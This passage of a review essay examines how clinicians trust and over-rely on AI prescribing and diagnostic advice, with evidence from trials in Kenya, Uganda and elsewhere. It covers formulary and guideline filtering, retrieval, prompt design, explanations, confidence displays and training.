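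In that version of the theory, clinicians judge the patient instead of the advice. They need less evidence of a problem to act when the system has given a warning, and more when it has not. The difference between the two thresholds represents their trust in the system. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates that small shifts in this kind of trust can significantly reduce performance. Someone who trusts a weak system too much may do worse than they would alone.

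Clinicians can only lose trust over errors they notice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

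The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. The correct effectiveness rating was 50 for both groups, but the physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for those labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest. Their own treatment choices had hidden the error, because at those rates about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and 48% of the others, making the labels appear right. How reliable a physician considered the AI did not predict how often they gave the drug.

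Clinicians notice local conflicts much more easily than unsafe advice, so their trust in a tool may depend more on how well it fits the formulary than on how safe its advice is.

Warning people about the risk of AI errors may make them slightly more likely to notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But people who notice one error may still accept the next, and there is little evidence that clinicians check more closely after a bad recommendation.

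One experiment tested more directly whether earlier errors affect later decisions. It varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports that the order did not affect whether they accepted later suggestions. This is evidence against a lasting general distrust, at least after diagnostic errors. But the physicians may not have recognised those errors, and they might react differently if the AI suggested a drug they know the pharmacy does not have.

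### Algorithm aversion

Evidence that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it fail is stronger outside medicine. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes their experiments, in which participants had a financial incentive to forecast well. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a less accurate human, even in a task where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error.

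These participants chose between forecasters rather than between good and bad forecasts from the same source. Their behaviour is most like that of a clinician who stops opening the tool, and it is no reason to expect such a clinician to reject harmful advice in particular. Use of the tool kept rising at Penda, so this kind of aversion cannot have been the main response there.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as algorithm aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. The narrower meaning is more useful for local conflicts. A clinician who ignores a recommendation because the pharmacy does not stock the drug has made a sensible decision, and calling it aversion would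 imply bias.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians accurate and inaccurate advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as AI advice. The reduction was similar for accurate and inaccurate advice, consistent with a general rise in scepticism. Radiologists also rated inaccurate advice a full point lower than accurate advice. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine rated it only 0.4 points lower and showed no clear aversion to AI. The radiologists' aversion was a response to the label, so it does not show how physicians respond to advice after an AI makes an error.

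Doctors may also ignore good advice because they are confident in their own judgement. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. The researchers suggest that this reflects algorithm aversion, especially among experienced examiners. But those examiners were more confident than their colleagues regardless of whether the AI was right, and that confidence alone could explain the result.

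### How directly the question has been answered

The claim that local conflicts make clinicians ignore good advice relies on evidence from different groups of clinicians. Some Penda clinicians said that conflicts with the Kenyan protocol could worry them. In other studies, clinicians who trusted AI less accepted less of its advice. If most advice is helpful and clinicians are poor at recognising when it isn't, a general loss of trust will lead them to reject more good advice than bad. Each step is plausible, but none of these studies followed the same clinicians from a local conflict to their later decisions about helpful and harmful advice.

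Penda's existing records are unlikely to answer this question. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, about 19 for each clinician in the trial, and rated only 42 as unsafe, less than one per clinician. That is too few to show whether any clinician's response to unsafe advice changed over time.

An experiment could answer the question more directly. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see several recommendations either for drugs that their clinic does not stock or for drugs that it does, with the recommendations equally good in both groups. Both groups would then judge the same mixture of helpful and harmful advice, all of it consistent with the local formulary and guideline. If the group that had seen the unavailable drugs followed both helpful and harmful advice less often than the other group, the conflicts would have caused general distrust. If it followed only the harmful advice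 less often, the conflicts would have led to closer checking.

To detect a difference of 0.5 in *d*, the researchers would need about 230 decisions on helpful advice and 230 on harmful advice in each group. With 12 decisions per clinician, that requires at least 77 clinicians in total. The researchers should also let clinicians choose whether to open the tool for some of the later cases. Otherwise the study would miss anyone who responded to the harmful advice by opening the tool less often.

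## Making AI advice fit the local formulary and guideline

Developers can remove many conflicts with local formularies and guidelines before a clinician sees the advice. They can write local rules into the model's instructions, give it passages from the guideline, train it on local prescriptions, or use ordinary software to check each drug against a stock table. These methods range in strictness from instructions, which the model may not follow, to the stock check, which it cannot override.

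### Instructions in the prompt

The cheapest method is to put local rules in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. Korom and colleagues published the prompts for AI Consult 2, and several instructions address complaints clinicians had made about AI Consult 1.

| Complaint about AI Consult 1 | Instruction in AI Consult 2 |
|---|---|
| It mistook Zefcolin for an antibiotic | Zefcolin is a cough syrup, usable in adults and children over two |
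| Its fluids for dehydration differed from the Kenyan protocol | Volumes and times for each degree of dehydration in children under five |
| It recommended tests that small clinics rarely perform | Do not count a test as missing if a higher-level facility would normally do it |
| It recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya | None of the prompts lists the medicines in stock |

Penda also made nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins the first choices for urinary infections. It told the model not to recommend co-trimoxazole first, because the drug is used in managing tuberculosis. Co-trimoxazole is a common first choice in the United States, so a model trained mostly on American text might well have suggested it.

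For most other illnesses, Penda simply told the model to follow local guidelines, such as those of Kenya's health ministry and WHO. That works only if the model has already learned what those guidelines recommend. The models that Tan and colleagues tested often could not even name the guideline behind a recommendation.

A short rule can also leave out an important exception. For severe dehydration in a child over a year old, the prompt gives 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram over 30 minutes, with no exception for severe malnutrition. For a severely malnourished child in shock, WHO's chart gives 15 mL per kilogram over an hour. The model may have learned this exception in training, and its input includes the arm measurement that would reveal malnutrition, but following the prompt's rule would give such a child a dangerous dose.

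Long prompts can also contradict themselves. In the instructions on vital signs, a missing breathing rate in a patient with a respiratory complaint is a yellow alert in one place and a red alert in another. One of Penda's sample answers, for a patient with chest pain, recommends an ECG and a blood test for heart damage, but neither is on the list of the clinics' tests and equipment that the researchers gave outside physicians. If the clinics do lack them, the sample teaches the model the kind of mistake that Penda was trying to prevent.

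### Retrieving the guideline

With retrieval, software searches the guideline for passages relevant to the patient and adds them to the prompt. The model then works from the original wording, including any exceptions, and the clinic can change the rules by replacing the document. But the search has to find every relevant page. Kenya's paediatric protocol covers the management of diarrhoea on page 36 and of malnutrition on pages 42 and 43, so for a malnourished child with diarrhoea the search must find both sections.

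Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Clean & Clear*, tested a retrieval system at University College London Hospital. A small language model picks the guideline that matches the doctor's question, then gives the numbers of the lines that answer it. The software prints those lines unchanged. The model therefore cannot misquote a dose, though it can still pick the wrong lines.

The researchers tested it on six guidelines, averaging 47 lines each. On questions they wrote themselves, it found every relevant line, but only 43% of the lines it returned were relevant. That share ranged from 85% for pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, to 10% for a hot swollen joint.

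Seven doctors then tried the chatbot. They rated 85% of its answers to the fixed questions as very relevant, but only seven of 16 answers to questions they made up about a patient. They found a major omission in one of those 16 answers and in one of 39 answers to the fixed questions, so the chatbot did not repeat its perfect score from the first test. The researchers ran each question five times in the first test but only once with the doctors, which may partly explain the difference.

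Doctors needed 90 seconds on average to find three answers by hand and 34 seconds with the chatbot. The real saving is probably smaller, because the 34 seconds cover typing the questions and waiting for the answers but apparently not reading them, and more than half of the returned lines may be irrelevant. A hospital's full collection of guidelines would also give the model many more chances to pick the wrong guideline.

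### Learning from local prescriptions

Local prescriptions reflect habits and constraints that appear in no guideline. Rajesh and colleagues, from the University of California, Los Angeles, Makerere University and a hospital in Kampala, used these prescriptions to adapt a model to children's epilepsy care in Uganda. Their records covered 332 patients at referral centre A and 367 at referral centre B. The model used a child's notes to predict which of ten anti-seizure drugs the doctor would prescribe, alone or in combination.

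The method, called MANANA, changes the model's instructions and leaves the model itself alone:

1. The model reads the notes and suggests three treatments.
2. A second copy of the model compares them with the doctor's prescription and drafts a lesson from any mismatch.
3. A third copy collects the lessons and revises the instructions, but only when the same pattern recurs in different visits.

The researchers used 50 patients from centre A for learning and another 20 to choose among the resulting instructions. The simpler version of the method produces a list of rules that clinicians can read and correct. One rule is to add levetiracetam before changing carbamazepine in a child who tolerates it but still has some focal seizures. The more successful version writes instructions for several specialist copies of the model, each looking for one kind of information in the notes.

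The table shows how often any of the three suggestions exactly matched the doctor's choice of drugs.

| Instructions | First visit, A | First visit, B | Third visit, A | Third visit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 37% | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Prompt written with clinicians' help | 66% | 66% | 76% | 72% |
| Learned from 50 patients | 77% | 73% | 90% | 84% |
| Team of specialist prompts designed from neurologists' review | 80% | 72% | 91% | 87% |

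At centre A's first visits, the learned instructions gained 40 points over the generic prompt, and the prompt written with clinicians' help gained 29. A clinic with no usable records could therefore get much of the benefit by having its own doctors write the prompt. Learning from records did about as well as the system designed from the neurologists' review, so it would suit places where neurologists have little time.

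Some of this gain is unrelated to local practice, because the general model used in the main experiment evidently had medical weaknesses as well as a tendency toward Western prescribing. With the same generic prompt, MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, matched 68% of single-drug prescriptions at centre A's first visits, compared with 44% for the general model.

Knowledge of the formulary also made only a modest difference. In the specialist system, one copy of the model was responsible for the local formulary. Removing it lowered agreement by an average of four points, the smallest loss from removing any of the five specialists tested. However, every system had to choose from the same ten drugs, which already ruled out the most obvious availability errors.

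High scores were easier to achieve at later visits because doctors usually kept the same drugs. They did so at 85% of second and third visits at centre A and 77% at centre B. Software that copied the last prescription would have matched those visits with a single suggestion. When the doctor did change the drugs, the learned method's three suggestions included the new treatment 39% of the time at A and 56% at B. The scores also don't account for doses, so they cannot show whether the method resolves conflicts over dosing.

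A model's recommendation can differ from the doctor's prescription and still be acceptable. Two neurologists reviewed 60 visits, mostly from patients whose prescriptions the model had failed to match when given the clinician-assisted prompt. They found the model's answer acceptable in 104 of 120 judgements. Their criticisms included that it recommended drugs that were hard to obtain locally and overlooked drugs on the formulary.

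### Deferring when unsure

The Ugandan method can also refer uncertain cases to a specialist. Each round of learning produces a slightly different set of instructions, and the researchers keep the five sets that did best on 20 patients reserved for this purpose. The method uses each of the five sets to rank treatments for the new patient. For each set, a treatment scores 0.85 if it is ranked first, 0.11 if second and 0.04 if third. The method's confidence in a treatment is the weighted average of its scores across the five sets.

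Suppose the five sets have equal weight, four list valproate first, and one lists it second. The confidence in valproate is then (4 × 0.85 + 0.11) / 5, or about 0.70. Confidence can exceed 0.85 if a set lists the same drug more than once, for example at different doses.

| Visits the system handles | Top suggestion matched the doctor, A | Top suggestion matched the doctor, B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
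| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

These figures imply that the top suggestion matched the doctor's choice in only about 50% to 55% of the less confident half, so the method sent specialists the right cases. But a country with few neurologists may be unable to refer half of its visits. In many of the confident cases, the child may have stayed on the same drugs, which is easy to predict. The researchers also set the cut-offs after seeing the results. A clinic would have to choose one in advance and check that it still worked as its patients changed.

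### Checking each drug against a stock table

Guidelines and old prescriptions don't show which drugs the pharmacy has in stock today. One neurologist in the Ugandan review suggested that clinicians enter the available or affordable drugs before each visit. A pharmacy with a computerised inventory could supply the same information automatically.

Developers should not leave the model to infer what is in stock. Rajesh and colleagues compared their method with TextGrad, another way of learning instructions from mistakes. The instructions TextGrad produced included assumptions about stock and cost that it could not have learned from the prescriptions.

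Suppose a woman has an uncomplicated bladder infection and the model proposes fosfomycin, which the clinic does not stock. The system could proceed as follows:

1. The model returns the drug, strength, form, dose and reason in separate fields.
2. The software converts any brand name to the generic name and searches the stock table. It does not find fosfomycin.
3. It looks up the guideline's choices for this infection, nitrofurantoin and a cephalosporin. It checks whether each is in stock and whether the patient's allergies, kidney function or pregnancy rule it out.
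4. It shows the clinician a recommendation or asks for help.

The result depends on the patient.

| Patient | Result of the checks | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Otherwise healthy | Nitrofurantoin is suitable and in stock | Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for five days, with a note that the model proposed fosfomycin |
| Kidney disease that rules out nitrofurantoin, and a past severe reaction to cephalosporins | Neither guideline drug is suitable, but a nearby pharmacy sells fosfomycin | Fosfomycin, marked as off the formulary, with the reason and the pharmacy's name |
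| The same patient, but no pharmacy nearby has fosfomycin | No suitable drug is available | No recommendation, and a request to call a senior doctor |

The alternative in step 3 should come from the guideline. If the software instead re-prompted the model until a drug passed the check, it would eventually get one that was in stock, but that drug might be a poor treatment for the infection.

Advice that names a drug class can avoid some of these conflicts without a table. Korom and colleagues describe a patient with a cold whose clinician had prescribed a tablet combining a steroid with a sedating antihistamine. AI Consult 2 recommended stopping it and considering a non-sedating antihistamine. The clinician, who could see what the pharmacy had, chose cetirizine. Naming a class works when its drugs are nearly interchangeable, but it would be risky for antibiotics, which differ in the bacteria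 they kill.

Fixed rules can work well for the conditions they cover. Before it introduced language-model tools, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its patient records. Within a year, its clinicians were following guidelines more than 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%. That comparison probably overstates the software's effect, because Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time and may have started above the national average. The decision trees gave clinicians little help with the many patients who did not fit them.

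Rwanda's community health workers have a similar problem with their phone app, which follows a fixed decision tree and had reached 1,500 of them by December 2024. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models for assisting community health workers* warns that the tree may not handle unusual symptoms or conditions outside its scope. A language model can respond to such cases, so it makes sense to let the model propose a treatment and then check that treatment against fixed rules.

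### Testing models on local cases

Models not built for East Africa already do well on written cases from the region. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases. Physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria without knowing who had written it. In the preprint, the clinicians averaged 2.86 for agreement with guidelines, and the models averaged 4.25 to 4.72.

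In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and had a sample of 524 question-and-answer pairs rated. The two best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, scored about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini-2 beat local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, but still outscored the clinicians.

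These results fit the record review at Penda, in which Agweyu and colleagues found that 99% of AI Consult 1's answers agreed with local guidelines. They suggest that models already recommend the usual treatment for most common conditions, and that the remaining conflicts concern supplies and details such as which antibiotic to try first.

The scores probably exaggerate the models' advantage in a clinic. A model can write a long, complete answer without effort, while a clinician answering hundreds of written questions may leave out steps they would take with a real patient. In Kenya, the clinicians scored only 2.58 for including all critical information. They did better on relevance to the local context, one of just two criteria on which they had more than a 90% chance of scoring 4 or 5. The written cases also don't account for pharmacy stock, so recommending a drug that has run out doesn't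 lower a model's score.

A test built from the guideline could find errors of detail more reliably. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) describes how to create one by retrieving passages from Kenya's national guidelines. But if the guideline is out of date, such a test will penalise a model for giving better advice.

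### What a filter can hide

The same drawback applies to any system that forces advice to fit local documents. In Bhutan, a filter based on the old medicines list would have replaced apixaban with dabigatran, which the ministry later dropped. A model that learns from local records can also repeat prescribing habits that arose from an old shortage. One of the neurologists explained that Ugandan doctors prescribe valproate more often than levetiracetam partly because valproate is easier to obtain. If levetiracetam became widely available, a model trained on the old prescriptions would still recommend valproate more often.

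Stock tables contain errors too. If the table lists a drug that has run out, the pharmacist will find the mistake as soon as the prescription arrives, but if it omits a drug that is on the shelf, a silent filter will remove that drug from the advice and nobody will know that the patient could have had it.

A filter could also make harmful advice look safe. In the record review, at least 101 of the 115 harmful answers fitted local guidelines, so even a perfect guideline filter would have reduced the share of harmful answers only from 7.8% to 6.9%.

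That small gain could easily disappear if clinicians checked filtered advice less carefully. Without a filter, they followed 58% of the harmful advice. If they followed more than 66% of the harmful advice that remained after filtering, more of it would reach the notes than with no filter. An increase of eight percentage points is quite possible if clinicians see a message that the software has checked the advice against Kenyan guidelines.

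This is a strong objection to silent filtering, but it does not justify showing clinicians unfiltered advice, because recommending a drug nobody can obtain wastes their time. The system can instead label each departure, as it does for the second patient in the bladder infection example. The label would show what the model proposed, which rule or list it conflicts with, and the date of that document. Every change needs a label except swapping a brand for an identical generic, which leaves the treatment itself the same.

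The wording should also state only what the software checked. A clinician can verify claims such as "in stock this morning" or "first choice in the 2022 guideline". "Approved" or a plain green tick may lead the clinician to assume that someone has also judged the treatment safe for this patient.

Neither Penda's trials nor the Ugandan study compared labelling advice that departs from the local formulary or guideline with silently filtering it out. The nearest evidence comes from the formulary alerts in Boston, which doctors could override. For every 100 alerts, software that blocked the orders would have stopped 37 inappropriate departures from the formulary, but also 48 appropriate ones. However, the doctors had chosen these drugs themselves, and might have overridden the alerts less often if an AI had suggested the drugs.

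Labels also have a drawback, because they give the clinician two treatments to compare. A neurologist who reviewed Rajesh and colleagues' systems found three similar suggestions more useful than three plausible but different ones. That is one reviewer's opinion, based on 20 patients, but a busy clinician might well feel the same way about seeing a guideline drug next to the model's choice.

A trial could settle this by giving some clinicians advice with departures from the local formulary or guideline labelled, and others the same advice with those departures silently filtered out. It would need to include cases where the local guideline is outdated or the stock table is wrong, since those are the cases where a label could help. It would also need cases where the advice fits the guideline but is harmful, to test whether either display makes clinicians less likely to catch the harm.

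## Explanations, interface design and training

Stock tables and guideline filters cannot catch harmful advice that fits the local rules, so clinicians have to catch it themselves. Developers and hospitals try to help them with explanations, confidence scores, quoted sources, a fixed order of steps, and training. A method works if clinicians then follow more of the helpful advice and less of the harmful advice. If they follow more of both or less of both, the method has mainly changed how readily they accept advice.

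### Explanations

Explanations made little difference in an early experiment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients described on a screen. The advice came from the AI Clinician, the sepsis model also used in the think-aloud study. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation showing which of the patient's measurements had most influenced the recommendation.

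The AI's recommended doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour without an explanation and 85 mL an hour with one, compared with no advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount either way. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them highly did not follow the explained advice more closely. Some said the measurements the AI highlighted made no physiological sense.

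There is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, so this experiment cannot compare how often doctors followed good and bad advice. It does suggest that a hospital should not choose between explanations by asking doctors which they find useful.

Language models can give their reasons in ordinary prose, which might be more persuasive than a list of measurements. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including its errors, in one of three formats.

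| Format of the advice | Correct diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Where there is a range, one end is for advice with a sound explanation and the other for advice with a faulty one. For the ranked lists, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

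Radiologists who saw the lists of five options accepted more than twice as much wrong advice and no more of the correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. A list of five antibiotics could similarly keep a prescriber from thinking of the guideline's first choice when it is not on the list.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI and by 7.2 points over the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. But radiologists accepted about as much wrong advice with the reasoning as without it. Some of the gain came from the model, which was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they found no significant advantage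 in the cases where every format was equally right or wrong. Since only four cases had wrong step-by-step advice, the 30% could easily change with different cases.

The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, even though the lists led them to accept far more errors. This is another reason to distrust such ratings.

Primary care doctors may not need an explanation of the AI's advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 of them to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a language model's explanation. Zewe reports in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the doctors did best with the prediction alone and that the language model's explanations helped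 them least.

Xu and colleagues also tested 623 laypeople on an easier task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole. Here the language model's explanations strengthened the effect of both correct and incorrect advice. Advice with explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for the prediction alone.

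The researchers describe experienced doctors as resilient to the AI's errors. However, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were few correct answers for bad advice to overturn. Bad advice could overturn more correct answers among doctors who usually get the diagnosis right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did, which does suggest that experience helps.

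Reviews have found no consistent benefit from explaining AI advice to clinicians. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that Jackson and colleagues examined, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Some studies found that explanations made clinicians accept correct advice more often, and three found that explanations did more damage when the AI was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise concludes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

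### Confidence scores

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and a clinician working alone would be right 75% of the time in both sets.

| What the clinician does | Correct decisions if the scores are calibrated | Correct decisions if only 70 of the "90%" recommendations are right |
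|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 150 | 150 |
| Follows all the advice | 150 | 130 |
| Follows only the advice marked 90% | 165 | 145 |

When confidence scores are calibrated, a clinician who follows only advice scored at 90% confidence accepts 90 of the 150 correct recommendations (60%) and 10 of the 50 wrong ones (20%). The same policy leaves the clinician worse off than working alone if the scores are overconfident.

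Calibration is not enough by itself. A model that gave 75% for all 200 recommendations would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone choose between them. A clinic would also need to check the scores on its own cases, because a model calibrated on American patients may be overconfident about Kenyan ones. The confidence score in the Ugandan epilepsy study measures how far several sets of instructions agree, so a score of 0.70 for valproate does not mean a 70% chance that valproate is the right drug.

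Few researchers have tested displays of an AI's certainty on clinicians. Jackson and colleagues found two studies. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty, possibly because they deferred to the AI. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

A newer trial had a more encouraging result. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for its advice on each case. Three language models from different families rated the advice,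 and the display used their average rating. The traffic lights applied to the AI's advice, whereas Penda's colours apply to the clinician's plan.

Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines all six cases, so some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting more of the correct advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points in those cases. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot separate their effects.

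This method depends on the other models detecting the mistake. They may be good at detecting an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound answer, but they would be less likely to detect one that they would make themselves. If all three had been trained mostly on American text, they could approve an American first-choice drug that the Kenyan guideline lists as second choice. For local conflicts, checking the answer against the guideline itself would be safer than having models vote.

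### Showing the source

Quoting the guideline gives clinicians a way to check AI advice, which might help them spot bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could revise their own.

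Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the passages | Took up CORA's correct answer | Gave up their own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
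| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported the answer, they were much more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Their judgement of the passages had some value, because they found support more often when CORA was right and they were wrong (71% of cases) than when CORA was wrong and they were right (48%). The danger is that they could be persuaded by the wrong answers that seemed supported.

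A quoted passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the advice is right. For the severely malnourished child in shock, an accurate quotation about severe dehydration would support the fast infusion but leave out the exception for severe malnutrition. A clinician who checked the quotation might become more confident in a dangerous dose.

These results do not prove that the passages caused the errors. No group saw CORA's answers without the passages, and physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated them more favorably. The most worrying figure, 65%, comes from only 23 decisions. However, the experiment used only the questions for which the system classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set, so more of the passages might be weak in ordinary use.

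Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that physicians would judge only the text, so their results don't show how clinicians respond when they can see a guideline's title and date. A date should help clinicians recognise advice from a replaced guideline, because the quoted passage may fully support that advice. Some Singapore pharmacists found doctors more receptive to advice based on their own hospital's guideline, so a familiar title could also make wrong advice more persuasive when it comes with an official-looking quotation.

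Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which participants see right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that contradict it, passages that only match its topic, or no passages. Showing half of the participants each passage's title and date would extend the experiment to local guidelines.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs ask clinicians to commit to a diagnosis or plan before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues compared this order with showing the AI's suggestion first. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and laypeople did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI reports that doctors deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

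Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may also perform worse when the AI is right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the model then compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review also found better performance when the AI went first.

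These findings are consistent with each other if AI advice is generally more persuasive when physicians see it before making their own decision. Seeing it first would then help when the model is usually right, as it was in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and hurt when the model is wrong. This remains an inference, because the trial included no deliberate errors and did not report separately how often physicians followed right and wrong advice. If it is correct, having physicians commit to an answer first makes them less likely to follow either kind of advice and does not by itself help them tell right from wrong advice.

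Even when clinicians answer before seeing the AI's advice, the share of advice they accept varies between studies. Dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study accepted only 10% of the correct advice that contradicted their answers, compared with 64% for physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. The tasks were different, and only Chanda and colleagues' physicians saw supporting passages.

In Everett and colleagues' study, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the physician did, although this difference could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions raised the second average to 723 seconds. An extra 57 to 92 seconds per patient would add about 30 to 45 minutes to a day with 30 patients. These cases were long and difficult, so the delay in a routine visit would probably be shorter.

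The trial also revealed a flaw that is easy to build into such a system. When physicians went first, the model received their answers before producing its supposedly independent analysis, so a physician could easily mistake a repetition of their own diagnoses for a second opinion. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

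AI Consult 1 had the same weakness, because it received the clinician's diagnosis and medication orders with each request. This may help explain why it endorsed some bad plans. A developer could instead send the model only the symptoms, examination findings and test results, save its answer, and then ask it to compare that answer with the clinician's plan. The developer would need to handle the notes carefully, since clinicians' descriptions of a patient often reveal what they suspect.

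Another approach is to make clinicians check a stated reason before they accept the advice. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate every passage before they could revise their answers. The session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question, including the physician's first answer. The physicians still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no group that skipped the ratings, so it is unclear whether the check prevented further errors.

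Asking clinicians a specific question about the patient might work better than asking whether the evidence supports the advice. Before showing a fluid dose for a dehydrated child, the software could ask whether the child is severely malnourished. The clinician can answer by measuring the child's arm, however convincing the model's reasoning sounds. But the developer has to know in advance that severe malnutrition is an exception, and a fixed rule, like a formulary check, could then often catch it without the clinician's help. Such questions are therefore most useful when the answer is missing from the patient's record.

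### Training and feedback

The 2025 and 2026 trials show that trained physicians still accept wrong advice, but not whether training makes them accept less of it. In the 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points even though they had taken a 20-hour AI course. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), every participant took the course before being assigned to a group, so there were no untrained physicians for comparison. The 2026 trial of accuracy ratings also enrolled only physicians with AI training.

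KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's announcement of a talk on this research, reports that a structured AI course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in another trial. Such a large gain would not be evidence of less over-reliance, because physicians could achieve it simply by following correct advice more often.

Knowing more about AI may not be enough to improve clinicians' decisions. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust, and greater knowledge of AI either made no difference to their decisions or was associated with worse ones, as in the antidepressant experiment.

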